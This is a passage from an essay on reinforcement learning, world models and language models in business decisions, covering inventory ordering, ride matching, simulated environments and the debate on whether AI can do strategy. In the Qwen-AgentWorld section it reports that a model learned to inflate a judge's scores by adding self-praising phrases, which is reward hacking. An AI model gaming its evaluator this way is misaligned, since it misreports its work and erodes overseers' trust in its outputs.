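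On 19 weeks of later records, this policy earned 79% as much as an imaginary buyer who knew the future. The standard "newsvendor" formula, which weighs the cost of an unsold unit against the cost of a missed sale, earned 65%. A model-free method trained on the same replays reached 78%, so using the stock equations directly added little. Amazon then divided 10,000 products at random between the new policy and its existing system for 26 weeks. The new policy held 12% less stock, give or take 6 points, with no detectable change in revenue. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to perishable goods and to products with two suppliers.

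Alibaba's system is newer and much larger. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 the system has ordered stock for every combination of product and warehouse that Alibaba manages on Tmall, more than one million in total. It too replays records, with estimates of demand for periods when a product had sold out, but its learning algorithm is model-free. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, a simple way to cope with a changing market.

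The researchers also built two rules from inventory theory into the policy. Under one, the neural network chooses a target stock level, and the order is that target minus the stock the firm already has or expects. The other ties orders to past and forecast demand. In a test on later records, a version without these rules held goods six days longer, and the share of days it was out of stock was 10 percentage points higher.

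None of Xie and colleagues' three comparisons with Alibaba's earlier methods was randomised. In July 2024, Alibaba tried the new policy on 10% of its imported products. The average time goods spent in stock fell by 9.5 days relative to the other 90%, and the share of days ending out of stock fell by 0.83 percentage points. But Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and some would probably have improved anyway. In the summer of 2025, imported goods spent 20% less time in stock than a year earlier, but much else could have changed in that time.

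The April 2025 comparison is more informative. By then the policy covered all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Alibaba simulated what its old methods would have done that month with the same delivery times. The new policy cut time in stock by one day for imports and two days for domestic goods, and products sold out about as often as before. Alibaba estimates that this saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs on stock worth 5 billion yuan. The gain is useful but small for a company of Alibaba's size.

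### Recommending songs and products

A streaming service cannot replay its records in this way, because they contain a listener's reaction only to the songs that the listener heard. The service could test on live users, but *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) points out that their feedback is slow and a bad policy may annoy them. Showing someone one item also changes that person's state, so the service can't go back and try another from the same starting point. A learned world model is most useful when records and live tests are limited in these ways.

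Spotify tested a learned model for building playlists several years ago. In *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023) trained a model on sessions with randomly shuffled songs to predict whether a listener would finish a song. An agent then practised on the model by building playlists one song at a time, and its reward was the predicted chance that the listener would finish each song. In a week-long randomised test on 2 million users, the researchers compared four policies, including this agent, with Spotify's existing system. The agent's listeners finished 10% more songs per session, but the confidence interval ran from 27% fewer to 47% more. The agent may have been as good as the existing system, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

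Planning also had little chance to help, because the model used to train the agent predicted each song separately, without regard to the songs before it. Under such a model, the best policy is to rank songs by their predicted chance of completion. Tomasi and colleagues tested this ranking too, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the agent's. They had a second model that took the order of songs into account, but found it much harder to train an agent on it.

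More recent simulators of shoppers vary widely in quality. *UserArena* (2026) repeated a shopping service's randomised test of two ways of ranking products, using 10,000 simulated users. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real difference in click-through rates, while five others reproduced less than 30%. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the difference. A simulator that recovers 71% of an effect can pick the better of two rankings, but it is less useful to a firm deciding whether the improvement is worth its cost. The test also covered only one pair of rankings.

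### Matching drivers and passengers

Ride-hailing is only partly exogenous. Requests arrive more or less regardless of how the company matches them, but every match moves a driver across the city and so changes which drivers are available later. In *GenMatch* (2026), DiDi's researchers replay the orders and drivers available at each moment in the company's logs, so they can measure only the immediate effect of a match.

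Lyft avoided the problem by learning directly from live rides. Its 2021 system has no learned world model. It estimates how much a driver at a particular place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. After each ride it moves the estimate towards the fare plus the value of the destination, much as Q-learning does. Suppose a driver can expect $190 by waiting. A $20 fare to a place where drivers can expect $180 is worth an extra $10. A $15 fare to a busy airport where they can expect $200 is worth an extra $25, so the driver should get the airport trip. Lyft feeds these differences to a conventional matching algorithm, which chooses the best set of pairs of drivers and riders across the city. The estimates adjust within hours when conditions change, as they did in Miami on New Year's Eve.

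*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft tested its reinforcement learning system for matching drivers with passengers by switching it on and off for whole regions at a time over a month. An ordinary randomised test would have been misleading because passengers in both groups would have drawn on the same pool of drivers. The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and the company estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

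DiDi's latest system makes the smaller decision of whether to briefly delay a poor match in case a better one turns up. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) uses a contextual bandit, a method that learns which option works best in a given situation but does not predict the situations that follow. The bandit grades each possible match, and a table that people can inspect converts the grade into a waiting time. For 21 days starting in December 2025, DiDi alternated between this system and its old one every 30 minutes in five Brazilian cities. The new system raised the trip completion rate by 0.49% and drivers' income by 0.50%, and cut passengers' cancellations by about 2%. Lyft's figures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so DiDi's half-hour periods may have been too short to keep one system's effects out of the other's results.

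These deployments are stronger evidence for using reinforcement learning in operational decisions than for using learned world models. Amazon and Alibaba replayed records through known inventory rules, while Lyft and DiDi used no world model. Only Spotify trained its agent on a learned model of how people respond, and its test showed no measurable improvement.

### Splitting strategy into parts

If the method works on decisions of this kind, a firm can divide its strategy into parts, use a model or a learned policy for the parts that meet the conditions, and leave people to set the goals and decide the rest. The companies above already do roughly this. At Alibaba, people set targets for availability and stock levels, and the system turns them into the weights in the reward. In the training for one set of offline tests, the weights made a drop of one percentage point in days out of stock equal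 to about two fewer days in storage.

The design of the reward can matter more than the algorithm. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of DiDi's reward that discourages needless waiting, a 0.49% gain in completed trips became a 0.47% loss.

The main objection is that the parts of a strategy interact. Suppose that cutting the price of a sandwich from $5 to $4 would attract a lunch crowd from nearby offices and triple the coffee shop's demand over the three days to 240, 360 and 300. If the shop cut the price but still ordered 100 a day, its total profit would fall from $500 to $300. If it kept the price at $5 and ordered 240 a day, it would lose $660. If it cut the price and ordered 240 a day, it would make $720. Separate pricing and ordering systems that each treated the other's decision as fixed would reject both changes, because either change alone reduces profit.

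The size of this problem varies from firm to firm. *SCOPE* (2026) links three learned policies, which choose what a retailer stocks, how much it reorders and how it routes deliveries. Removing the learned links reduced the total value by 4.9% on data from the Chinese retailer JD.com, but by only 0.2% on data from another, Dingdong. However, training all the policies together from scratch on the Dingdong data produced 16% less value than training them in stages, which favours dividing the problem and then connecting the parts.

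Amazon's researchers have worked out one way to connect them. Suppose the shop's fridge holds 150 items, but the best separate orders for sandwiches and salads add up to 180. A coordinator can charge both products for space and raise the charge until the orders fit. Each ordering policy then maximises

Rλ = R − λwI

where R is the product's ordinary profit, λ is the charge for a unit of space, w is the space one item takes up and I is the number in stock. Each policy cuts the items that earn least for their space, without needing any information about the other product.

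In *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to forecast these charges and tested it on a year of records for 250,000 products. On average, stock exceeded the storage limit by 2.4%, compared with 5.3% for a standard ordering formula with a conventional planner, and profit was slightly higher. The system had not yet handled real orders, and its theoretical guarantee holds only if a change in one product has a limited effect on total orders. Amazon had records for hundreds of thousands of products but only one history of its storage capacity, so the researchers invented 100 others for the test.

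Some strategic choices can be handled similarly. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) searches for the best layout of a spare-parts network by estimating how each candidate would perform in daily operation. In a case study based on Amazon's North American warehouses, the calculated savings from its designs were 30.5% greater than those from a conventional search. The method needs a list of possible designs and a good model of how each would run.

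The shop's price cut lacks both. A charge for fridge space makes the ordering policy account for scarce space, but it doesn't show that a lower price would bring in office workers who have never visited the shop. Someone has to think of changing the price and the order together, and needs a reason from outside the shop's records to expect the lunch crowd.

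## Third view: language models supply the missing knowledge of the world

The coffee shop has no records of a lunch crowd, but many published texts describe one. A language model, a program trained to predict the next word in text, has learned from accounts of cafés near offices, price wars, loyalty schemes and failed promotions. Supporters of the third view argue that such a model already contains a good deal of knowledge about how customers, firms and software behave. An agent that starts with this knowledge doesn't have to work out the dynamics from its own few trials.

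The owner could ask a language model what would happen if a sandwich cost $4. It might predict that office workers would come at noon and recommend ordering more sandwiches. It might also suggest selling beans by subscription, which isn't in the shop's table. The ability to suggest new actions is this view's greatest attraction, because MuZero and the ordering systems at Amazon and Alibaba can only choose among actions that somebody has already listed.

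Outside knowledge also helps when data is scarce. After 20 weeks at the high price, 10 of them good, the owner could only place the chance of a good outcome between 30% and 70%. Suppose a language model's estimate is 50%, and the owner trusts it as much as 80 more weeks of records. The plausible range narrows to about 40% to 60%. But if the shop is unusual, the same trust makes the estimate less accurate. If only 4 of the 20 weeks had been good, the records alone would give an estimate of 20%, while combining them with the language model's estimate would give (40 + 4) / 100, or 44%.

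### Practice where real trials are costly

Sherry Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents have reached superhuman performance in games, mathematics and coding because trials there require few resources. Elsewhere a single trial can take days, as when an agent trains a machine learning model, or months, as in a laboratory.

Slow results also upset the learning algorithm. By the time a reward arrives, the policy has changed, so standard methods weight each action by how much more likely the new policy is to choose it:

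π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

If every update makes an action 5% more likely, the ratio of its new probability to its original one after 50 updates is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5. A few old trials then dominate what the agent learns. Common algorithms limit the ratio to prevent this, but doing so may discard most of the information.

Yang considers three ways around costly trials and finds each insufficient. An agent that copies experts does badly in situations the experts never faced. An agent that learns only from fixed records has to be pessimistic about everything outside them, and usually learns one task at a time. Simulators that engineers write by hand leave out much of reality. Yang therefore proposes a learned world model, W = (T̂, R̂, Ĝ), whose three parts predict the dynamics, the rewards and the tasks the agent is likely to face. The agent would practise mostly in W and act in the real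 world only occasionally. Each real result would correct both the agent and the model. The model would also predict how much time and money each action would take, so that the agent could try quick, inexpensive actions first.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI research. A language model predicts how proposed experiments will turn out, and the system runs a few of the most promising. The system then adds the real outcomes to the records the model uses for its next predictions.

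### A language model as the simulator

The most direct design has a language model write the environment's response. In the notation of *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the prediction is

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | d, hₜ, aₜ)

Here d is a written description of the environment, hₜ is the history of actions and observations, aₜ is the agent's next action, and ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted observation. If the agent types a command to list the files in a folder, the model writes the list that a real computer would display. This makes it a language world model, and an agent can practise in it much as Dreamer's actor practises on imagined rollouts.

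In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on more than 10 million interaction records. The records cover seven domains, none of which is a business: software tools, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems.

Training has three stages. The first uses most of the records and trains the model to predict each response word by word. It also includes specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Many responses merely repeat the request, so the researchers leave most of the words in those responses out of the loss. The second stage uses 7,094 worked examples, each containing reasoning about what an action will do, followed by a prediction of the result. The third stage is reinforcement learning on about 92,000 further records.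 Another language model scores each prediction on factual accuracy, realism and three other qualities. These scores make up 90% of the reward, and automatic checks make up the rest. During this stage, the model learned to raise its score by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The automatic checks were one of the remedies.

On 2,170 real interactions, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 for prediction quality, up from 54.7 before this training. GPT-5.4, which has since been superseded, scored 58.3, the highest of the general-purpose models compared. In another experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal records alone also raised scores in the three other text-based domains by 5 to 12 points. This supports the third view because it suggests the model learned something general about how software responds.

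The researchers then trained agents inside the simulation. In one test, they had the model generate 1,000 fictional worlds, each with its own search engine and facts, and an agent practised looking things up in them. After 60 training steps, the agent's score on WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the real web, had risen from about 34% to 50.3%. The score of an agent that practised on a live search engine for the same number of steps rose from about 34% to 45.6%.

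Accurate prediction of the web can't explain this result, because the facts were invented and the model's predictions were worse in search than in any other domain, with a score of 37.8. The advantage seems to have come from harder practice. Zuo and colleagues told the simulator to keep complete answers out of its search results, so the agent had to open pages to find them. By the end it opened about 4 pages per task, while the agent trained on the live web opened about 1.5.

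A test with software tools shows how much the simulator depends on the instructions people give it. When the model simulated the tools without special instructions, practice in the simulation lowered an agent's score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the instructions described the hidden state of the system and specified errors to introduce, the score rose to 36.1%. The researchers had derived those descriptions from records of real tasks. For the coffee shop, the hidden state would include the number of regular customers, which the owner can't see.

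Even a known state may be hard to describe to the model. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment can be too large to fit in a prompt, so the model may lack a fact the result depends on. The environment's responses also don't always show what has changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* gives the example of deleting a file, which may produce no informative output.

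A language model's general knowledge was also not enough on its own. Zuo and colleagues trained a model specifically to predict how environments respond, then used it to simulate 4,000 environments of a type absent from its training data, in which an agent handles everyday work such as email and scheduling. Practice in these simulations raised the agent's scores on two tests from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose language model, was the simulator instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the benefit depended on the specialized training.

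### A simulator written as code

A language model can also write a program that makes the predictions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes building a simulation in this way from using the language model itself to simulate the world. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can read such a program, run it again with identical results and test it line by line.

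Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) introduced an agent that works this way in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*. The agent acts, records what happens, and has a language model write Python functions that take a state and an action and return the next state and the reward. The program has to agree with the recorded interactions. It must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner can use it to find a sequence of actions that earns the reward. Suppose the agent has seen a key and a locked door but has never used either. A program in which keys do nothing fits the records, but offers no way through the door. The optimism requirement favours a program in which the key opens the door, so the agent tries the key. If this fails, the language model revises the program.

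In simple grid-based worlds, WorldCoder needed fewer interactions than deep reinforcement learning. Planning also takes little computation, because the planner runs the finished program without calling the language model. But finding a plan can still be hard even when the program is correct. When *OPINE-World* (2026) tested WorldCoder on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, WorldCoder mastered layouts with two boxes but used up 24 hours of computing time on layouts with three.

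WorldCoder also assumes that an action always has the same result, so it couldn't represent the shop's 50% chance of keeping its regulars. *CASSANDRA* (2026) proposes a method for learning random dynamics and compares it with a version of WorldCoder in a simulated business. It does not use that version to predict profit, because profit in the simulation is partly random.

Google DeepMind has applied the idea to games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a game's written rules and records of play, and had it write the game as a Python program. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), such a program needs functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, identify whose turn it is, return the rewards and report what each player can see. Monte Carlo tree search,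 the method MuZero uses, can then plan with the program. On a set of new board games, this combination played better than a language model that chose its moves directly.

Lehrach and colleagues checked their programs by comparing the predicted moves with those in randomly played games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that a program can pass this check and still not be good enough for playing well. Random play seldom reaches the situations in which rare rules matter. If a rule applies to one move in 1,000, a program that omits it is right 99.9% of the time, but a good opponent may steer the game towards that move. Similarly, a program that perfectly predicted the coffee shop's ordinary weeks might omit the lease clause that lets the landlord raise the rent when takings double.

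Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, also do without the planner. They gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various games and control tasks. The agent read the code, wrote a program that chose the actions, then tested and improved it. It beat model-free reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks. In DoorKey, where the player must fetch a key to get through a door, it took 1,789 steps to reach the target success rate, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3.

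In their most informative experiment, they withheld the source code. The agent had only task descriptions, documentation of the controls and the chance to test its programs, but it still solved DoorKey every time. Across the 16 tasks, the agent scored higher with the source code on eight, the same on five and lower on three. This is the best evidence here that a language model's general knowledge can replace a great deal of trial and error. However, these are well-known public benchmarks, so the model's training data may have included their source code.

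The outcome was different when the agent had only a fixed set of records and couldn't test anything. In a simulated kitchen where successful demonstrations were scarce, programs written with access to the simulation's source code completed all four tasks in 92% of attempts, compared with 3% for programs written without it. The source code contained the positions of the objects and the thresholds for completing each task, which general knowledge of kitchens doesn't include. A firm considering an expensive new strategy is in a similar position to the agent without the source code.

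Zhang and colleagues found that their programs did worse than established methods on simulated walking and on handling objects with a robot hand, both of which require precise continuous control. They do not conclude that reinforcement learning is obsolete, and they think their approach is most promising for simulators and other systems defined by software. They warn that a policy may fail if the available code differs from the real environment.

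### A language model with a statistical engine

Pang and Sayama (2026), in *Business World Model*, give the language model a smaller role. They write that business has no universal laws like those of physics. This weakens Yang's case for one general model, because Yang cites the fact that the same physical laws apply everywhere. Pang and Sayama also write that language models alone do not capture the states or dynamics of a business. In their system, language models interpret the goal and explain the answer, while a conventional program does all the calculations.

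The case study is a digital subscription business with 965,991 subscriptions. The goal, written in ordinary English, was to reduce the churn rate (the share of customers expected to leave) by at least 0.1 percentage points among the 10% of subscriptions used most often. Total revenue could fall by no more than $20,000 a month.

Language models turned this goal into a formal specification and found the relevant data, actions and prediction model. The prediction model, a logistic regression, estimated each subscriber's probability of leaving from how often and how widely they used the service, how long they had subscribed and what they paid. The engine calculated the present churn rate and revenue, then recalculated both with the price in the chosen records lowered by 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% in turn, running the regression again each time. Of the discounts that met the goal, which included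 15%, the engine picked 10% because it lost the least revenue.

In this design, the same inputs always give the same numbers, so a manager can check the language model's explanation against them. The firm can add a new action or prediction model just by entering it in a database.

But the case study tests only whether the system can carry out a calculation, not whether the discount would work. Suppose customers on annual contracts pay $8 a month and 2% of them leave, while customers on monthly contracts pay $10 and 5% leave. A regression that includes price but omits contract type will associate the $8 price with 2% churn. If the firm offers its monthly customers a 20% discount, the engine will predict that their churn falls from 5% to 2%. But these customers would still be on monthly contracts, and the discount may not keep any of them. Pang and Sayama report no live campaign or randomised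 test of discounts that could reveal such an error. Their simulation also leaves out rivals' responses and the possibility that subscribers will learn to wait for the next offer.

The target was also modest, at a tenth of a percentage point of the selected group, or about 97 subscriptions. A plan that only just met both conditions would give up roughly $200 a month for each of those subscriptions.

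This hybrid is probably the easiest of the three designs for a firm to adopt, because it uses data and statistical models that many firms already have. However, it lacks most of the third view's advantages, because the language model contributes no knowledge of how customers behave and the list of actions is again fixed in advance.

### The management flight simulator

Rohit Krishnan wants to model the whole firm. In *The future of work is world models*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argues that managers will soon supervise more AI agents than employees and will need a system for testing "what if" questions before they act. He describes a property company whose occupancy falls after a competitor cuts prices. The system would compare the effects of matching the cut, holding prices and spending more on marketing. It would learn from actions and outcomes at hundreds of companies, which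 would partly make up for each firm having only one history.

Krishnan's *Can we build a management flight simulator?*, published on Strange Loop Canon, describes a first attempt. The term "management flight simulator" comes from John Sterman, who proposed in the 1990s that managers should practise in simulations as pilots do. Krishnan's program, Vei, arranges a company's emails, messages and documents chronologically and uses them to build a record of the company's state. The user can go back to any moment, change a decision and compare possible continuations.

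Krishnan tried Vei on Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001 and whose emails became public through litigation. He chose 30 October 2001, when the executive Sherron Watkins wrote a follow-up note about accounting concerns she had raised with the chairman, Ken Lay. Vei compared several responses, using language models to play the people involved and write the messages they might have sent. A separate forecasting model rated taking the matter to the audit committee best and keeping it private worst.

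Krishnan notes that this agrees with common sense, which makes it weak evidence. Nobody can find out what would have happened if Enron had gone to its audit committee, and any language model trained on public text has been trained on accounts of Enron's collapse. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar company, hide everything after the decision and check whether the program could predict what happened next. Even that would only test its forecasts for the option the company chose. Krishnan calls Vei's forecasts of wider outcomes "advisory at best" and describes the program as very much in its early stages.

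A reader of the earlier essay, who has installed large business systems for more than 25 years, raised a different problem. Much of what determines how a company works is tacit or political, such as who can block a decision, and never enters its records. A simulator built from emails and documents would miss some of this, however good its language model was.

### Hidden effects in company software

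Some of what a firm's staff know is written down only in the firm's own systems. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the effects of rules hidden in such systems. The test took place in a practice version of ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests. This version contained more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are procedures that run automatically when certain data change.

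In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. One workflow lowers the security clearance of anyone who has more than three items. A second workflow then removes any item that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded.

The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, an agent had to complete a job of about 13 steps without breaking any stated constraints. Gupta and colleagues ran these tasks once with the software's ordinary responses and once with audit logs that listed every change in the database.

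| Model | Completed the job, ordinary responses | Also kept to the constraints, ordinary responses | Also kept to the constraints, audit logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 14% |

In 134 other tasks, the models had to predict which changes an action would cause, or identify the action that had caused a given set of changes. Accuracy was below 30% on both kinds of task. The models tended to predict the obvious change and miss the others. For example, they predicted that a new support request would appear in the table of requests, but not that it would also change a table of performance measures.

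Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so these percentages don't show what agents can do today. The underlying problem remains, because general reading won't reveal that a particular company lowers an employee's clearance at the fourth laptop. A new employee wouldn't know this either, but could find out. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend that agents try small actions to discover the rules, build a predictive model of the workflows and correct it when a prediction fails. This is model-based reinforcement learning applied to a firm's dynamics. Language models then play a smaller but still useful part, as the starting point for a model that the agent must learn inside the firm.

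### Fluent prediction and causal knowledge

Critics of the third view object that a language model can write a convincing forecast without knowing what causes what. Shops often cut prices because trade is already bad, so many of the shops in stories about price cuts may have closed. A model that had learned only this pattern might advise the coffee shop against the $4 sandwich for a reason unrelated to the price's effect. Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions came to include self-praise, which shows that training can reward a plausible style as well as accuracy.

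The best reply is that records of interaction, unlike ordinary text, contain an action and a real system's response to it. In most of the software records, the agent that chose the action had seen the same history that the language model sees, so the model is unlikely to attribute to the action an effect that came from a hidden reason for choosing it.

Zuo and colleagues offer evidence that this kind of training teaches models the consequences of actions. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to predict how environments respond, then ran it as an agent in a terminal. The share of its explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and its task success rate rose from 33% to 40%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time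 trying variations. After the training, it predicted that the server would check the recipient's address before the route, so it changed the list of valid addresses instead, and the messages went through.

That is causal knowledge in the sense that matters to an agent, because the model correctly predicted the results of changes it had not yet made. But it is knowledge of software, which manuals describe in detail and researchers can run millions of times. Managers act on unrecorded conversations and hunches, and they can't restart a market to see the effect of a different price.

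Yang's proposal to correct the model with occasional real trials only partly solves the problem, because some decisions can't be tested first. If a language model predicts a lunch crowd, the coffee shop can sell $4 sandwiches for a week and count the customers. But a firm considering whether to buy its largest competitor can't run a trial before it decides.

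## Fourth view: strategy turns on what past data do not contain

A firm can't rehearse buying its largest competitor, and it has usually never made a similar purchase. Many scholars of business strategy, and some economists, think that such decisions separate successful firms from the rest, and that nobody can learn to make them from records of past business. They don't object to algorithms that order stock. In March 2026 the journal *Strategy Science* devoted a special issue to the question "Can AI do strategy?", with contributions from both sides.

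### What makes a decision strategic

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, describe strategic decisions as commitments of resources and courses of action that shape a firm's long-term performance. These decisions are complex, interdependent, high-stakes and partly irreversible. Feedback is slow and noisy, and there are no clear precedents or rules.

Suppose the owner of the coffee shop is thinking of signing a ten-year lease on a second shop, next to a site where a developer plans to build offices. The lease will pay only if the menu, opening hours and staffing suit office workers, so the owner can't judge it separately from those choices. If the second shop fails, the owner will still owe rent every year, which could ruin the first shop too. The owner has never run two shops at once, and the offices don't exist yet.

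It will also take years to tell from the results whether the location is good. Suppose a good location earns $10,000 a year more than an average one, and luck makes annual profit vary with a standard deviation of $20,000. After n years, the standard error of the average annual profit is $20,000/√n. The $10,000 difference would be twice the standard error only after 16 years, which is longer than the 10-year lease.

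A decision that is rare for one firm may have many precedents across firms. Most firms make few acquisitions, but there are records of how stock markets reacted to thousands of them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to the special issue, reports that machine-learning models trained on such records can outperform human decision makers at predicting the market's reaction to an acquisition. These predictions are useful, but the reaction reflects what investors expect of an acquisition, which may differ from how it turns out.

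The same introduction sorts strategic questions into four levels, extending a "ladder of causation" by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

| Level | Question | Example for the coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if X continues? | How many sandwiches will customers want tomorrow? |
| 2 | What happens if we do X? | How many regulars will a high price drive away? |
| 3 | What would happen if we did Y instead? | Would a $4 sandwich attract a lunch crowd, as it has elsewhere? |
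| 4 | What model would make Z possible? | What kind of business could serve people who never visit a café? |

Amazon's ordering system works at the first level, and a language model that has learned about other cafés may help with the third. The fourth view is mainly about the fourth level. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues write that the data for judging an idea at this level are largely unavailable and "must be generated by a costly launch of the strategy". Their examples include Sam Walton's plan to arrange Walmart's shops geographically to solve a supply problem.

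### A theory that tells a founder what to test

Felin and Holweg (2024) give the best-known statement of this view in *Theory Is All You Need*. They argue that AI predicts from data, while people can reason from a causal theory, and that a theory can justify a belief the existing data don't support. They call this mismatch a "data–belief asymmetry". People can also use a theory to choose which experiment to run, and the experiment produces new data.

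Their example is heavier-than-air flight. When the Wright brothers took up the problem in 1899, most recorded attempts had failed, and the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash three years earlier. The Wrights thought flight was possible if they could solve the separate problems of lift, power and control. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they expected from published tables, so they built a small wind tunnel and measured about 200 wing shapes. They made their first powered flight in December 1903.

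The owner of the coffee shop might have a theory that office workers stay away because the noon queue is slow, regardless of sandwich prices. The owner could test this theory by taking orders by phone for a week. The shop's records contain no phone orders, so a world model trained on those records would have no basis for predicting the result.

Felin develops the argument in the special issue's debate, Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate*, and concludes that AI cannot do strategy. His case rests on four claims:

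- A system trained on records favours what was common in them.
- The most valuable strategies look unpromising on those records.
- A person with a causal theory can create the data that settle the matter.
- An AI system can't form such a theory.

Some evidence supports the claim that trained systems favour the familiar. Felin cites a study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools. These investors invested more in companies that resembled past successes, and less in the unusual ventures that occasionally become very large.

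Part of this problem may come from the tool's objective. Suppose a familiar start-up has a 30% chance of returning three times the investment, and a novel one has a 2% chance of returning 100 times. A tool that predicts the chance of success will rank the familiar start-up higher, although its expected return is 0.9 times the investment and the novel one's is 2 times. Changing the objective would correct that, but the data would still be sparse. Records of 100 such novel start-ups have a 13% chance of containing no successes, in which case a model trained on them would predict a return of zero for the next one.

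Many famous strategies that proved valuable looked unpromising at first, but most ideas that look unpromising are bad. Other people had theories of flight too, and we remember the ones that worked. Felin partly answers this by citing Gius's finding that start-ups judges disagree about are the most likely to succeed. This would help an investor choose among plans, but a founder who disagrees with everyone still can't tell from the disagreement who is right. The Wrights also had more supporting data than the example implies. Birds fly, and Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before he died. In the same debate, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School points out that the Wrights built on 30 years of aviation research.

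The Wrights did settle their question by experiment, because a wind tunnel test takes minutes and a broken model wing costs almost nothing. Flight therefore lacked the slow feedback and expensive failures that help make a decision strategic. The owner can test phone orders in a week, but can fully test the second shop only by opening it. If the expense of creating strategic data is an argument against AI, it is also an argument against founders.

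The claim that AI can't form and test a theory is the weakest of the four. WorldCoder tries a key it has never used on the assumption that it will open the door. The data did not support that assumption, and trying the key produces the data to check it, though only in a very simple world.

Felin defends the claim with a thought experiment he developed with Holweg. In their example, a language model trained on every scientific text up to 1633 would have answered that Galileo was wrong to believe the Earth moves round the Sun, because that was the view in most of the texts. But Galileo had a telescope, and a scholar with only the same books might well have thought him wrong too. Galileo should be compared with a system that could also choose where to point the telescope.

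Researchers at the University of Zurich have built something close to Felin's imagined model. Their Ranke-4B models learn only from texts written before a cut-off date, such as 1913. Felin writes that such models can't reason about new problems, but he reports no experiment that tested them on a problem people solved after the cut-off date. The models are also small, with about 4 billion parameters, compared with 397 billion in the larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld.

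His argument is stronger when he asks how people find useful combinations. Any set of known ideas can be combined in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of them worthless. On his account, people use a theory to pick out the few worth considering, and the theory may introduce elements that nobody had thought relevant. An AI system would need some equivalent way to narrow the search.

### Risk and uncertainty

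In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Risk exists where "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances is known" (quoted in Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world*, 2026). Uncertainty arises when a situation is so unusual that no such group exists, and therefore nobody can attach well-founded probabilities to the outcomes.

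If 3 in 100 espresso machines break down each year, the shop faces a risk and can insure against it. Whether the offices next to the second shop will fill with workers is uncertain in Knight's sense. Suppose the lease would earn $200,000 over its life if the offices filled and lose $100,000 if they didn't. The owner should sign if the chance of their filling is above one in three. But if the owner can defend any figure from 10% to 70%, the expected result could be anything from a loss of $70,000 to a gain of $110,000.

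A world model that must output a single probability might output 40%, and a planner will then sign the lease for an expected gain of $20,000. The planner treats that 40% the same as one based on a thousand similar leases. Its designers could instead make it plan for the worst probability in the range, which would avoid this mistake but also rule out almost everything new.

*Are the Futures Computable?* (Townsend, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) applies Knight's distinction to the AI tools that new ventures use to gather and analyse information. In a commentary on that paper, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues reply that AI forces a rethinking of Knightian uncertainty itself. How much of this uncertainty AI could remove depends largely on why the probabilities are missing. If the owner hasn't seen the records of other cafés beside new offices, a model trained on those records can turn some of the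 uncertainty into risk. But if the result depends on a tenant company that nobody has founded yet, there are no relevant data to train a model on.

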